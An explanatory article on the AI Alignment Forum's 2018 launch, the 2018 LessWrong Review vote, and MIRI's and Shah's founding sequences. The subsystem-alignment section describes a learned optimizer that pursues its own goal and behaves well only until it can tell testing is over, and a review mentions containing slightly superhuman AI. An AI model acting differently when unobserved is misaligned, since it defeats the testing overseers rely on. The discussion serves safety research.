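# The AI Alignment Forum in 2018: its launch, founding sequences and leading posts

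## The 2018 launch, the Forum's rules and the later vote on its posts

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do, or try to do, what people want. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, the site opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team built the Forum, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and artificial intelligence. For the launch, the team arranged three series of introductory posts, called sequences. In January 2020, LessWrong's users voted on the best posts of 2018, and a post from one of those sequences came first.

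The founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field in 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on agent foundations, the basic mathematics of systems that reason and pursue goals. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, also favoured theory. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies building advanced AI, worked more with machine learning.

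Much of the theory uses terms from decision theory. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes after each possible history of what it has seen and done. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent can choose between a sure outcome worth 4 and a fair coin toss for 10 or nothing, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an expected utility maximizer tosses the coin. One of the Forum's first big arguments was about whether a very capable AI would have to maximize expected utility, and how much anyone could learn about its behavior from that.

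### From the Agent Foundations Forum to the launch

Before the Forum, alignment writing was scattered across the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team, the researcher Paul Christiano's AI-Alignment.com, LessWrong, and MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which was the direct predecessor. The EA Forum page dates that site to around 2015, although Oliver Habryka, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), credits MIRI with building and maintaining it for two years.

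The old site was awkward to maintain and hard for new researchers to get into. The larger problem was that it focused on agent foundations, which is one approach to alignment, and by 2018 the people running the site wanted researchers with other approaches in the same conversation. For several months they and the LessWrong team discussed building a replacement on LessWrong's code. At the launch, Habryka announced that the old site would close within weeks, that its content had moved to the new site and that its old links would lead to the new pages.

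The beta began with invited researchers and some posts copied from LessWrong. MIRI's summer fellows soon added many more when they spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them all at once, which annoyed readers who would have preferred them spread out. The same exercise had produced about two posts a year earlier. One user who wrote a lot of mathematics found that copying a formula linked the two copies, so editing one also changed the other, but the change didn't show until the post was saved.

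Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock made up the development team. The Forum had three founding sequences. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote *Iterated Amplification*, on training AI using the judgment of people assisted by other AI systems. Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, on whether an AI can learn what people want. The plan was to release about one post a day for six to eight weeks, starting with *Embedded Agency*.

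### Two sites and two scores

Habryka described a tension in most sciences between specialists, who want to talk to people who already know the background, and newcomers, who need somewhere to learn and prove themselves. The team therefore ran two websites with shared accounts. Only members could post and comment freely on the Forum, but their posts and comments also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anybody could reply. Outsiders' LessWrong posts and comments appeared on the Forum only if a member promoted them, and during the beta only administrators could do so.

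There were also two kinds of karma, the score that posts and users earn from readers' votes. LessWrong displayed a main score that combined votes from both sites, with a smaller one beside it for Forum karma, while the Forum displayed only Forum karma.

A student with no ties to any of these institutions might read a post from *Embedded Agency* on LessWrong and comment on a gap in its argument. The comment appears on LessWrong immediately and can earn ordinary karma there, but researchers who read only the Forum won't see it until a member promotes it. It then appears on the Forum too, where it can earn Forum karma. The student still owns the comment, can answer members who reply to it, and can vote on Forum content, but can't post there at will. If members keep promoting and upvoting the student's work, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a candidate for membership.

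The Forum had 50 to 100 members at launch, and its founders said it would add new ones rarely and slowly. They planned to let one moderator from each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI invite people, reasoning that researchers knew the field better than website designers did.

A survey of people invited to the beta drew 34 responses and gives some idea of what they wanted to read. Respondents were asked to imagine seeing one post a day and to rate how often each type of content should appear, from 1 (once a year) through 4 (once every week or two) to 5 (a third of all posts).

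| Type of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theory of the kind MIRI or CHAI produces | 4.4 |
| New machine learning work of the kind OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams produce | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
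| Forecasting with no special bearing on alignment | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The steps on that scale are far from equal, so the means are useful for little beyond ranking the types. The ranking suits a forum intended to cover more than agent foundations, since theory and machine learning scored nearly the same. The respondents also seemed relaxed about sharing a platform with LessWrong. They rated whether the link would make them contribute less or more on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference. The median was 3 and the mean was 3.7, with only one respondent answering below 3.

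Some people outside the Forum minded more. Under the beta announcement, one LessWrong user complained of "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". The same user rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-interest sections. Another hoped that everyone would one day be able to compute karma from whichever group of voters they chose, which would make the Forum one filter among many.

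The founders had said that Forum karma should show what technical researchers think of a topic, which helps readers who cannot judge a proof unaided. But users also had Forum karma scores, which publicly ranked the people writing the posts on LessWrong. Specialists' need for a quieter place to talk justifies restricting who may comment on the Forum. It is a weaker reason to display Forum karma on LessWrong, and the complaint seems fair on that point.

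### The vote on the posts of 2018

A year later, the LessWrong team raised another weakness of karma. Votes and comments come in while a post is new, and they favor exciting or controversial posts. A careful post may get few comments because it leaves less to criticize. *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019) therefore proposed reviewing the previous year's posts once the excitement had worn off. The team wanted to reward authors for work that lasts, find out where the community agreed, and gather posts for a book.

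Nominations came first, in late November 2019. Users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate any post from 2018 and explain how it had been useful. More than 2,000 posts were eligible, and 75 received the two nominations needed to advance. In the next phase, anyone could write a review. In *The Review Phase*, Pace (2019) asked for reviews that described how a post had changed the reviewer's thinking, analysed its place in a wider debate, or checked individual claims. He soon shifted the emphasis from verdicts to information that would help others decide, because reviewers who focused on judging posts were writing less useful reviews. By the end, 39 users had written 120 reviews.

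Voting closed on 19 January 2020. According to *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020), each voter first sorted posts into five groups: No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. The software turned the groups into numbers, which the voter could then adjust under a system called quadratic voting. Each voter had 500 points. The first vote on a post took 1 point, the second took 2 more, and the *n*th took *n* more, so *n* votes on one post took *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. Ten votes for a single post took 55 points, compared with 10 points for one vote on each of ten posts. Votes against a post took as many points as votes for it. Because each additional vote on a post takes more points, the system encourages people to spread their points and save large votes for posts they care about a great deal. One voter used 465 of the 500 points to cast 30 votes against a single essay, *Realism about rationality*.

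Of 430 eligible users, 59 voted. A typical post got votes from 17 people. Two or three moderately enthusiastic voters could change its score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places.

The team also made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed posts from fewest nominations to most instead of shuffling them, and the team later estimated that 15 to 30 percent more people voted on the posts near the top. The team also miscalculated negative votes, so that a voter's first vote against each post used no points. (The formula above has the same flaw, since it assigns zero points to a vote of −1.) The team corrected this by reducing the negative votes of the 18 people who had exceeded their point limit because of the error, which moved a few posts by one place and fewer by two or three. It also threw out one ballot that had somehow used 10,000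 points.

None of this puts the top of the list in doubt. *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the *Embedded Agency* sequence, scored 209. *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky that defends the institute's style of research, scored 183. An essay on honest argument came third with 133, and Christiano's post on how suddenly AI might transform the economy came fourth with 98. Lower down, neighboring posts differ by a point or two, so their exact rank means little.

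The team also published the totals from Forum users alone. The table compares the two counts for the main alignment posts, with scores in brackets.

| Post | Author | All voters | Forum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agents* | Demski and Garrabrant | 1st (209) | 1st (101) |
| *The Rocket Alignment Problem* | Yudkowsky | 2nd (183) | 2nd (81) |
| *Arguments about fast takeoff* | Christiano | 4th (98) | 4th (60) |
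| *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* | Shah | 13th (76) | 5th (53) |
| *Paul's research agenda FAQ* | Alex Zhu | 20th (70) | 11th (36) |
| *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* | Christiano | 38th (48) | 10th (38) |
| *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* | Yudkowsky | 44th (39) | joint 36th (12) |
| *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* | Christiano | joint 46th (36) | 13th (31) |
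| *Towards a New Impact Measure* | Alex Turner | joint 62nd (14) | joint 50th (8) |

The two groups agreed on the first four places, but the specialists' preferences differed after that. Forum users gave 31 of the 36 points for *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, in which Christiano defines the term, and 38 of the 48 for his question about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain an unwanted optimizer. Everyone else was close to indifferent to both posts. An essay by Pace on common knowledge placed 5th overall but joint 21st among Forum users. Turner's post, which proposed a penalty to keep an AI from changing the world more than its task requires, did poorly with both groups.

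The book came out in December 2020 as *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, five pocket-sized volumes with 41 of the top-voted essays and some extra pieces for context. *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (Ben Pace, 2020) lists ten pieces in the volume on alignment, including *Embedded Agents*, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Shah's post, and a small debate on Christiano's program made up of Zhu's FAQ and two replies by Yudkowsky. Christiano's question about circuits went into the volume on curiosity. The book leaves out Turner's post and *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, although it includes Yudkowsky's *Challenges*, which finished only two places above *Clarifying* in the full vote. A pair of opposing essays probably makes better reading than a definition, and the editors had kept some discretion from the start.

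The vote became a yearly habit. LessWrong now cuts each year's thousands of posts down to about 50.

### The choice of a forum over a journal

The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. They thought a forum was now the better choice because the internet could allow faster and more comprehensive peer review. The team repeated the argument in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), naming immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking as the advantages.

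The Forum succeeded in attracting a large volume of writing. By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or very roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Membership had hardly changed, at 50 to 100 people, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member. But by then outsiders could submit work directly to the Forum, which promised a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection.

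The FAQ aged less well as an introduction for beginners. It still recommended the three founding sequences and a newer one. A reader who had followed that advice in late 2021 commented that *Embedded Agency* had been a confusing place to start, and another pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

It is harder to say whether the Forum delivered peer review, but the 2018 Review provides one of the few measurements. If karma reflected considered judgment well, it should predict how posts fared in the vote a year or more later. A LessWrong user calculated the correlation across the 75 posts and got 0.36, or 0.43 without one essay that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. This modest correlation probably understates the true one, since the calculation covers only posts good enough to attract two nominations,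 and leaving out weak posts tends to shrink a correlation. Even so, it does not support treating karma as a substitute for peer review.

In 2026 a group of alignment researchers set out to provide peer review through a new publication, the Alignment Journal. Their first announcement said that online forums avoid the slowness of academic publishing but generally give up certified quality and standing with institutions to do so. *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies* (April 2026) criticizes the Alignment Forum by name. It argues that distribution there is extremely fast and a few papers get deep scrutiny, but that feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible", and all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. Universities also give researchers no credit for the time they spend on it. The organizers proposed to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to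 publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it alongside the paper.

Several people from the Forum's early days are involved in the journal. *The Alignment Journal Organization Personnel and Scope* (September 2026), which appeared on the Forum, lists Christiano as an adviser and Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote some of the most upvoted reviews in the 2018 Review, as a senior editor. The organizers also planned to announce submissions on the Forum so that readers could volunteer to review them. The journal looks more like an addition to the Forum than a rival, and it would not publish everything the Forum does. Its scope excludes agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and its editors would probably reject the fictional dialogue about rockets that the Forum's readers ranked second out of 75.

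The founders were right that a forum would be quick and that people would use it. Their claim that it could also do a journal's reviewing has held up less well, at least according to researchers who know the Forum from the inside. It is still unclear whether a journal can do better. *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026. That month its home page showed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewer yet.

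## The case for agent foundations: The Rocket Alignment Problem and Embedded Agency

Voters in the 2018 Review gave the top two places to posts from MIRI, both about research that at first seems to have little to do with AI. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which appeared on MIRI's website on 3 October 2018, explains why anyone would do such research. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, sets out the research problems.

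### A world without calculus

Yudkowsky's dialogue takes place in a world where people build aircraft and aim cannons well but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alfonso has heard that Beth's institute worries about dangerous "spaceplanes", perhaps ones possessed by evil spirits, and he expects its staff to be designing better fins. Beth has the more basic worry that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody alive can describe a path that would.

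Alfonso suggests steering along the way, or aiming at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives. When Beth asks what path his rocket would follow, he answers that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She asks for a simplified version, but he doesn't give one, objecting that real rockets have to fly through wind. Beth complains that nobody can find the fault in a design this vague, because whatever problem a critic raises, the designer can reply that his rocket won't have that problem. She wants mathematics largely because it lets two people find out which of them is wrong.

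Beth's own research is on the "tiling positions" problem, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and returns to its starting point again and again, on a perfectly round planet with no air. When Alfonso points out that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, Beth agrees. She uses cannons because the mathematics for them already exists, and because anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy. Since nobody can solve it, she concludes that the landing must be a long way off.

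MIRI's real counterpart is the problem of tiling agents, in which an agent must build a successor that keeps its goals and can itself do the same. Beth's other project, "logical undiscreteness", is an attempt to calculate a rocket's position from its changing acceleration by adding up smaller and smaller vectors, which readers will recognize as integral calculus. The project stands for logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. Alfonso's jibe about old-fashioned space travel refers to MIRI's doing much of its work in formal logic, which most AI researchers had long since given up as a way to build intelligent machines.

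MIRI's newsletter presented "The Rocket Alignment Problem" as an illustration of MIRI's research and of how well anyone understood alignment. The dialogue's claim is about what kind of knowledge is missing. Beth thinks the present chance of success is about zero, not that a rocket will almost work and then fail because the pilot lacks small enough vectors. She keeps telling Alfonso that he draws "much too straight a line" between her mathematics and future designs. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon through a perfect vacuum wouldn't make anyone safe, but engineers could add steering jets to that rocket and have some chance.

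### Objections to the analogy

The dialogue helped some readers understand MIRI's work. One wrote that it was the first thing to make clear that MIRI studied decision theory puzzles because it saw them as signs of confusion, not because it expected future machines to fail at those puzzles in particular. Others never noticed that Beth's world lacked calculus, so MIRI changed the opening line to give a better hint. One reader new to MIRI's work came away less convinced of its value, partly because they thought real AI researchers were likely to be more competent than Alfonso.

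Several readers noticed that Yudkowsky had left out MIRI's main reason for fearing a failure with AI, which is that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. The builders of a rocket that misses the Moon can build another. One reader wrote the missing scene, in which Beth explains that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Defenders replied that an analogy has to fit only where its author uses it, and that the arguments about catastrophe were available elsewhere. That fairly describes what Yudkowsky was trying to do, but without the threat of catastrophe, Beth has a weak case for urgency. She puts the trajectory problem first because it will probably take the longest, which matters much less if engineers can lose a few rockets and keep working.

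Without the danger, trial and error looks attractive. One commenter proposed fitting a curve to the relation between the Moon's position and the rocket's thrust, with no theory of gravity, and having mathematicians put together a rough model between launches. A reviewer described an equivalent for AI, which was to build systems slightly more capable than people, contain them with security that only a far more capable system could defeat, and learn from what they do. MIRI's defenders doubted that basic research could produce results on that kind of schedule. The reviewer also offered a possible reply, that there is no theoretical reason to expect the behavior of slightly clever systems to carry over to extremely clever ones. The disagreement depends mostly on whether it does, and a story about rockets contains no evidence on that.

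The same reviewer also thought the dialogue was biased in MIRI's favor, because readers know that calculus exists and therefore that Beth is right from the first line. By contrast, the mathematics that MIRI was looking for might not exist, or might not help much if it does. A rocket's pilot can set its thrust and direction, but the reviewer could not say what the corresponding controls on a superintelligent agent would be, even given a good theory of how it reasons. A later post from the company Conjecture, *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, makes a similar but milder point, that Newtonian mechanics would have been quite useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because there were many other problems to solve.

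MIRI had a better argument, from real history, that such a theory might exist. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search all of it, but the idea explains what a practical program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to do the same for general intelligence in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda behind much of MIRI's work. They conceded that applications have often come before theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people. Chess is a single, well-chosen example, and a game with fixed rules is an easy case, but it does make Beth's hope seem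 less eccentric.

### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the sequence, begins with a character named Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

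There is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it discards programs that conflict with what it has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, which is bigger than any of the worlds it considers.

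Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller separating her from it. The world is larger than she is, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can think about and improve herself. She is also made of the same material as everything else, and some of her parts may end up working against her. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting research problems into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though they warn that the four are intertwined.

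### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

The usual advice to an agent is to work out the value of each action and take the best one. Alexei can do this because the game gives a result for every sequence of buttons he could press. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, and if she knows her own program well enough, she may be able to deduce what she will do. The standard formula for the probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 for any action she is certain not to take.

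The problem gets worse if the agent reasons by proof. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes $10 it gets *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

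Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the design looks safe because taking $5 is never better. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. The argument also relies on the convention in logic that an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.

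1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".
2. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. Checking this requires only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own formal system can prove it.
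5. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The logic is sound, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating "if it takes $10 it gets $0" as a forecast of what would happen, when the statement is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the extra time lets the agent find the proof.

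"Embedded Agency" acknowledges that its example cheats slightly, because the agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs and act on the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here, since the correct payoffs are so easy to prove. But someone could rewrite the universe to do exactly the same thing in a more complicated way, and the spurious proof might then be the shortest.

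The division by zero disappears if, as people often suggest, a real agent can never be entirely sure of its own action, but the agent's expectations can still be unreasonable. For example, a robot might always turn left and know that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it turn right. It will expect a right turn to go badly, because it would only turn right if it were broken, so it keeps turning left for no good reason.

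Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what the action does. This works better, but a rare random act can have different results from a consistent policy. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might benefit from one unpredictable theft, since even an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character could not have predicted it. The same interviewer would never hire an applicant who steals as a policy.

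People take the $10 without difficulty, and nobody expects a future AI to struggle with this choice. The example matters because a seemingly sensible method fails even though everything in the problem is known and the agent only has to choose the larger sum. It shows that a common way of writing down "what would happen if I did this" is wrong when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. It does not show that AI systems trained by other methods have the same fault.

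### World-models, successors and subsystems

Emmy has trouble forming accurate beliefs, even before she has to choose an action. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses, then raises the probability of those that predict well. If it gives a hypothesis an initial probability of 1/8, its predictions will never do worse than that hypothesis by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total. This strong guarantee compares the agent only with hypotheses it already has, and an agent smaller than its world generally can't include the true one. Its probabilities may then be badly calibrated or swing back and forth forever, and there is no general guarantee that it will act well.

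Suppose instead that Emmy does know the true laws of physics but can't work out most of what follows from them. Probability theory can't represent this, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically. Treating unproved mathematics as ordinary uncertainty and updating on each new proof doesn't work either, because the beliefs never stop oscillating. MIRI had a partial answer in logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant and others published in 2016. Roughly, it requires that the agent's beliefs can't be exploited by bets that someone could compute quickly, rather than by any possible set of bets.

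Robust delegation is the problem of trusting a successor more capable than oneself, or one's own later self. The study of tiling agents belongs here, and Löb's theorem causes trouble again. Emmy might want to reason that her successor will act only on what it can prove, and that whatever it can prove is true. If the successor uses the same formal system as she does, she would need to prove, for every statement, that if it is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, her system could then prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. If an agent instead trusts its future self without any reasons, it can put off a task forever, always confident that it will do the task later.

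The successor also needs the right goal, and a measure that usually tracks what people want can stop tracking it when optimized hard. One response is to optimize less hard. A "quantilizer" starts from a range of actions that people trust on average, ranks them by the imperfect measure, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the measure is off by at most *c* on average over the trusted range, it overrates the chosen action by at most *c*/*f* on average. With an average error of 0.1 points, the average overestimate could reach 1 point when choosing from the top tenth, and 10 points when choosing from the top hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant like the idea but ask where the trusted range would come from. They also worry that users will be tempted to keep lowering *f*, since results seem to improve right up to the point of failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make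 its successor a quantilizer.

The last of the four problems concerns an agent's own parts. Engineers often solve a hard problem by searching through a huge number of programs for one that performs well, as machine learning does. The winning program may itself search for ways to reach some goal, and that goal only has to match the engineers' goal during testing. Such a program is the unwanted optimizer in Christiano's question about small circuits. If it could tell when testing was over, it might behave well only until then.

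Demski and Garrabrant show how little testing can prove with the example of a program that is meant to print 1 forever, where a single 0 is a catastrophe and nobody can read the code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for an extremely long time and then print 0. The longest such wait increases with the length of the program faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable general rule can give a reliable length for the test. This is a result about the worst case, and it depends heavily on nobody being able to read the code. Demski and Garrabrant say the problem would be easy if people could examine the code, so the example is as much an argument for interpretability as for new theory.

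### From research program to policy campaign

The 2019 paper covers largely the same problems as the 2014 agenda but justifies them differently. Soares and Fallenstein had picked topics for their use in alignment, choosing ones that were open to immediate progress, neglected by other researchers and risky to hand over to an AI. Demski and Garrabrant present theirs as an intellectual puzzle, closer to science than to engineering. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while relying on confused basic concepts. They cite Yudkowsky's rockets when they explain that they aren't linking each problem directly to a way that AI might fail. In a footnote they acknowledge that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of this. Developers might do the same, and the paper doesn't take up the long argument over whether the theory is needed for safety.

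By the time the Forum's readers encountered and voted for the program, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main line of work. MIRI says it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, but that its main effort in 2017–2020 went into new alignment projects that involved much more engineering.

MIRI made a larger change in 2023. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the danger, and MIRI now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It planned to work mainly on policy and public communication and continue research at a lower priority. In December 2024, a member of its communications team, answering a question from Roko (2024) on the EA Forum, wrote that MIRI still did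 some alignment research, "though much less than before".

The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) said its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's sponsorship, before deciding to part ways. One reader found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's new strategy, arguing that a halt to AI development is useful mainly for what people do with the extra time. Someone on MIRI's side replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, but added that it was good the work existed.

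That is a judgment about the program's prospects and doesn't refute any of the mathematics. But Beth's case for cannonballs assumed that her institute had time to become less confused, and MIRI no longer believed it had that time. Another commenter first thought the split was a serious mistake, but after talking to the team decided that it would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda. Several former members applied for funding through a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, but it received only relatively small amounts. The researchers seemed likely to have to apply for grants individually.

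## Value Learning and the dispute over coherence arguments

MIRI's problems would arise for an agent with almost any goal. The third founding sequence, *Value Learning*, was about how an AI might get a good goal, and in particular whether it could infer what people want from what they do. Shah began publishing it in early November 2018. The first part was mostly other researchers' essays on ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer from human behavior a utility function that a very capable AI could safely maximize. After a break, he resumed in December with his own posts on whether such an AI needs a utility function at all. In January 2019 he moved on to narrower learning, such as learning how people want a particular kind of task done, and he finished the sequence in early February.

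### Why behavior does not fix values

To infer what a person wants from what they do, an AI has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. The simplest assumption, that people always do what best serves their wants, is false because people make mistakes. An AI that relies on it will treat the mistakes as wants and pursue them very competently. In his contribution to the sequence, Christiano considered an AI with unlimited data and computing power. He called this the easy version of the problem and argued that it is still hard.

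A result by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows why. Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning, although there is an elevator beside them. At least three explanations fit her behavior.

| Account | Value of stairs | Value of elevator | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least |
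| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs, whatever she values |

The accounts all fit what she does every morning, so watching her for another year won't show which is right. Asking her won't either, because her answer is also behavior, and a perfectly anti-rational person gives the same answers as her rational twin. Even her complete policy, covering every situation she could ever meet, wouldn't settle it. Let R be a function that scores everything she might do. The policy of a rational person who wants R also fits an anti-rational person who wants −R and a person who wants nothing. Yet an AI that tried to help her would keep the stairs open if she were rational and might wall them up if she were anti-rational.

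Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this problem can't be solved by preferring the simplest account, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Every account that fits has to reproduce the woman's policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The fixed-rule account is hardly any longer, because it consists of that program plus a statement that she wants nothing. A rational account can be almost as short. It gives her 1 point whenever she does what the program prescribes and 0 otherwise, and has her choose whatever earns the most points. A third account, which reverses both the points and the way she chooses, takes only a few more symbols. The true account is probably longer than all three, because separating her wants from her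 biases takes extra information that doesn't help predict what she does. A preference for simplicity would therefore count against it.

People infer what others want by assuming a lot about what other people are like. Shah left open the possibility that developers could build similar assumptions into an AI. But those assumptions might be slightly wrong. An AI that assumes a gambler knows the odds, for example, would conclude that he enjoys losing money. Two more essays in the sequence discussed this problem.

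### The coherence post

Researchers had a reason to keep using utility functions despite all this. They argued that people shouldn't expect to find a way to exploit an AI much cleverer than they are, since the AI could find the same weakness and fix it. They also argued that anything nobody can exploit must look like an expected utility maximizer. If so, mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent AI except its utility function, and aligning it only requires getting that function right.

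The second step relies on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent loses something by its own standards if its choices break certain rules. For example, an agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and be willing to pay a penny each time it swaps a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it pays to swap for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the drink it started with and three pennies fewer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a related theorem about preferences between gambles. If an agent's preferences never go round in circles and satisfy a few other axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

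In December 2018, Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepted these arguments and denied that they reveal much about what an AI will do. By goal-directed behavior he meant, informally, behavior that looks aimed at bringing about some outcome. His argument uses a construction that others had found before him. Take any policy at all, and for a history *h* and an action *a* define

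U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows that policy scores 1 at every step, and any agent that departs from it scores less, so the policy maximizes U. The same method produced the short rational account of the woman on the stairs.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors, so that it twitches left on an even number and right on an odd one, and the numbers it draws count as part of its history. Over three seconds it draws 4, 7 and 1 and twitches left, right, right. U gives it the maximum 3 points, while a robot that twitched the wrong way once would get 2. If the robot breaks down in the fourth second, a suitable U awards a point for breaking down at that moment. A robot that tries to twitch as often as possible also maximizes a utility function, but unlike the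 first robot it has a goal, which would give it reason to prevent breakdowns and perhaps to gather spare parts.

A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a flaw. If an episode can end, an agent might give up one point to keep the episode going and collect more points later. The fix is to give the agent 0 forever once it departs from the policy. Shah replied that he had been assuming an episode that never ends, where either version works.

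The construction works because utility can depend on the whole history. If the agent with the drinks cares only about the state of the world at the end, and would rather have more money, then tea with three pennies fewer is worse than tea. But if history counts, "tea after a round of swaps" is a different outcome from "tea all along", and the agent may prefer it. Limiting utility to states rules out pointless twitching by an agent that prefers some state and could be bringing it about instead. It still allows some trivial cases, since an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything. Shah objected that states leave out some of what matters, such as whether somebody kept a promise, and that nobody had shown why an AI's utilities should be limited in this way.

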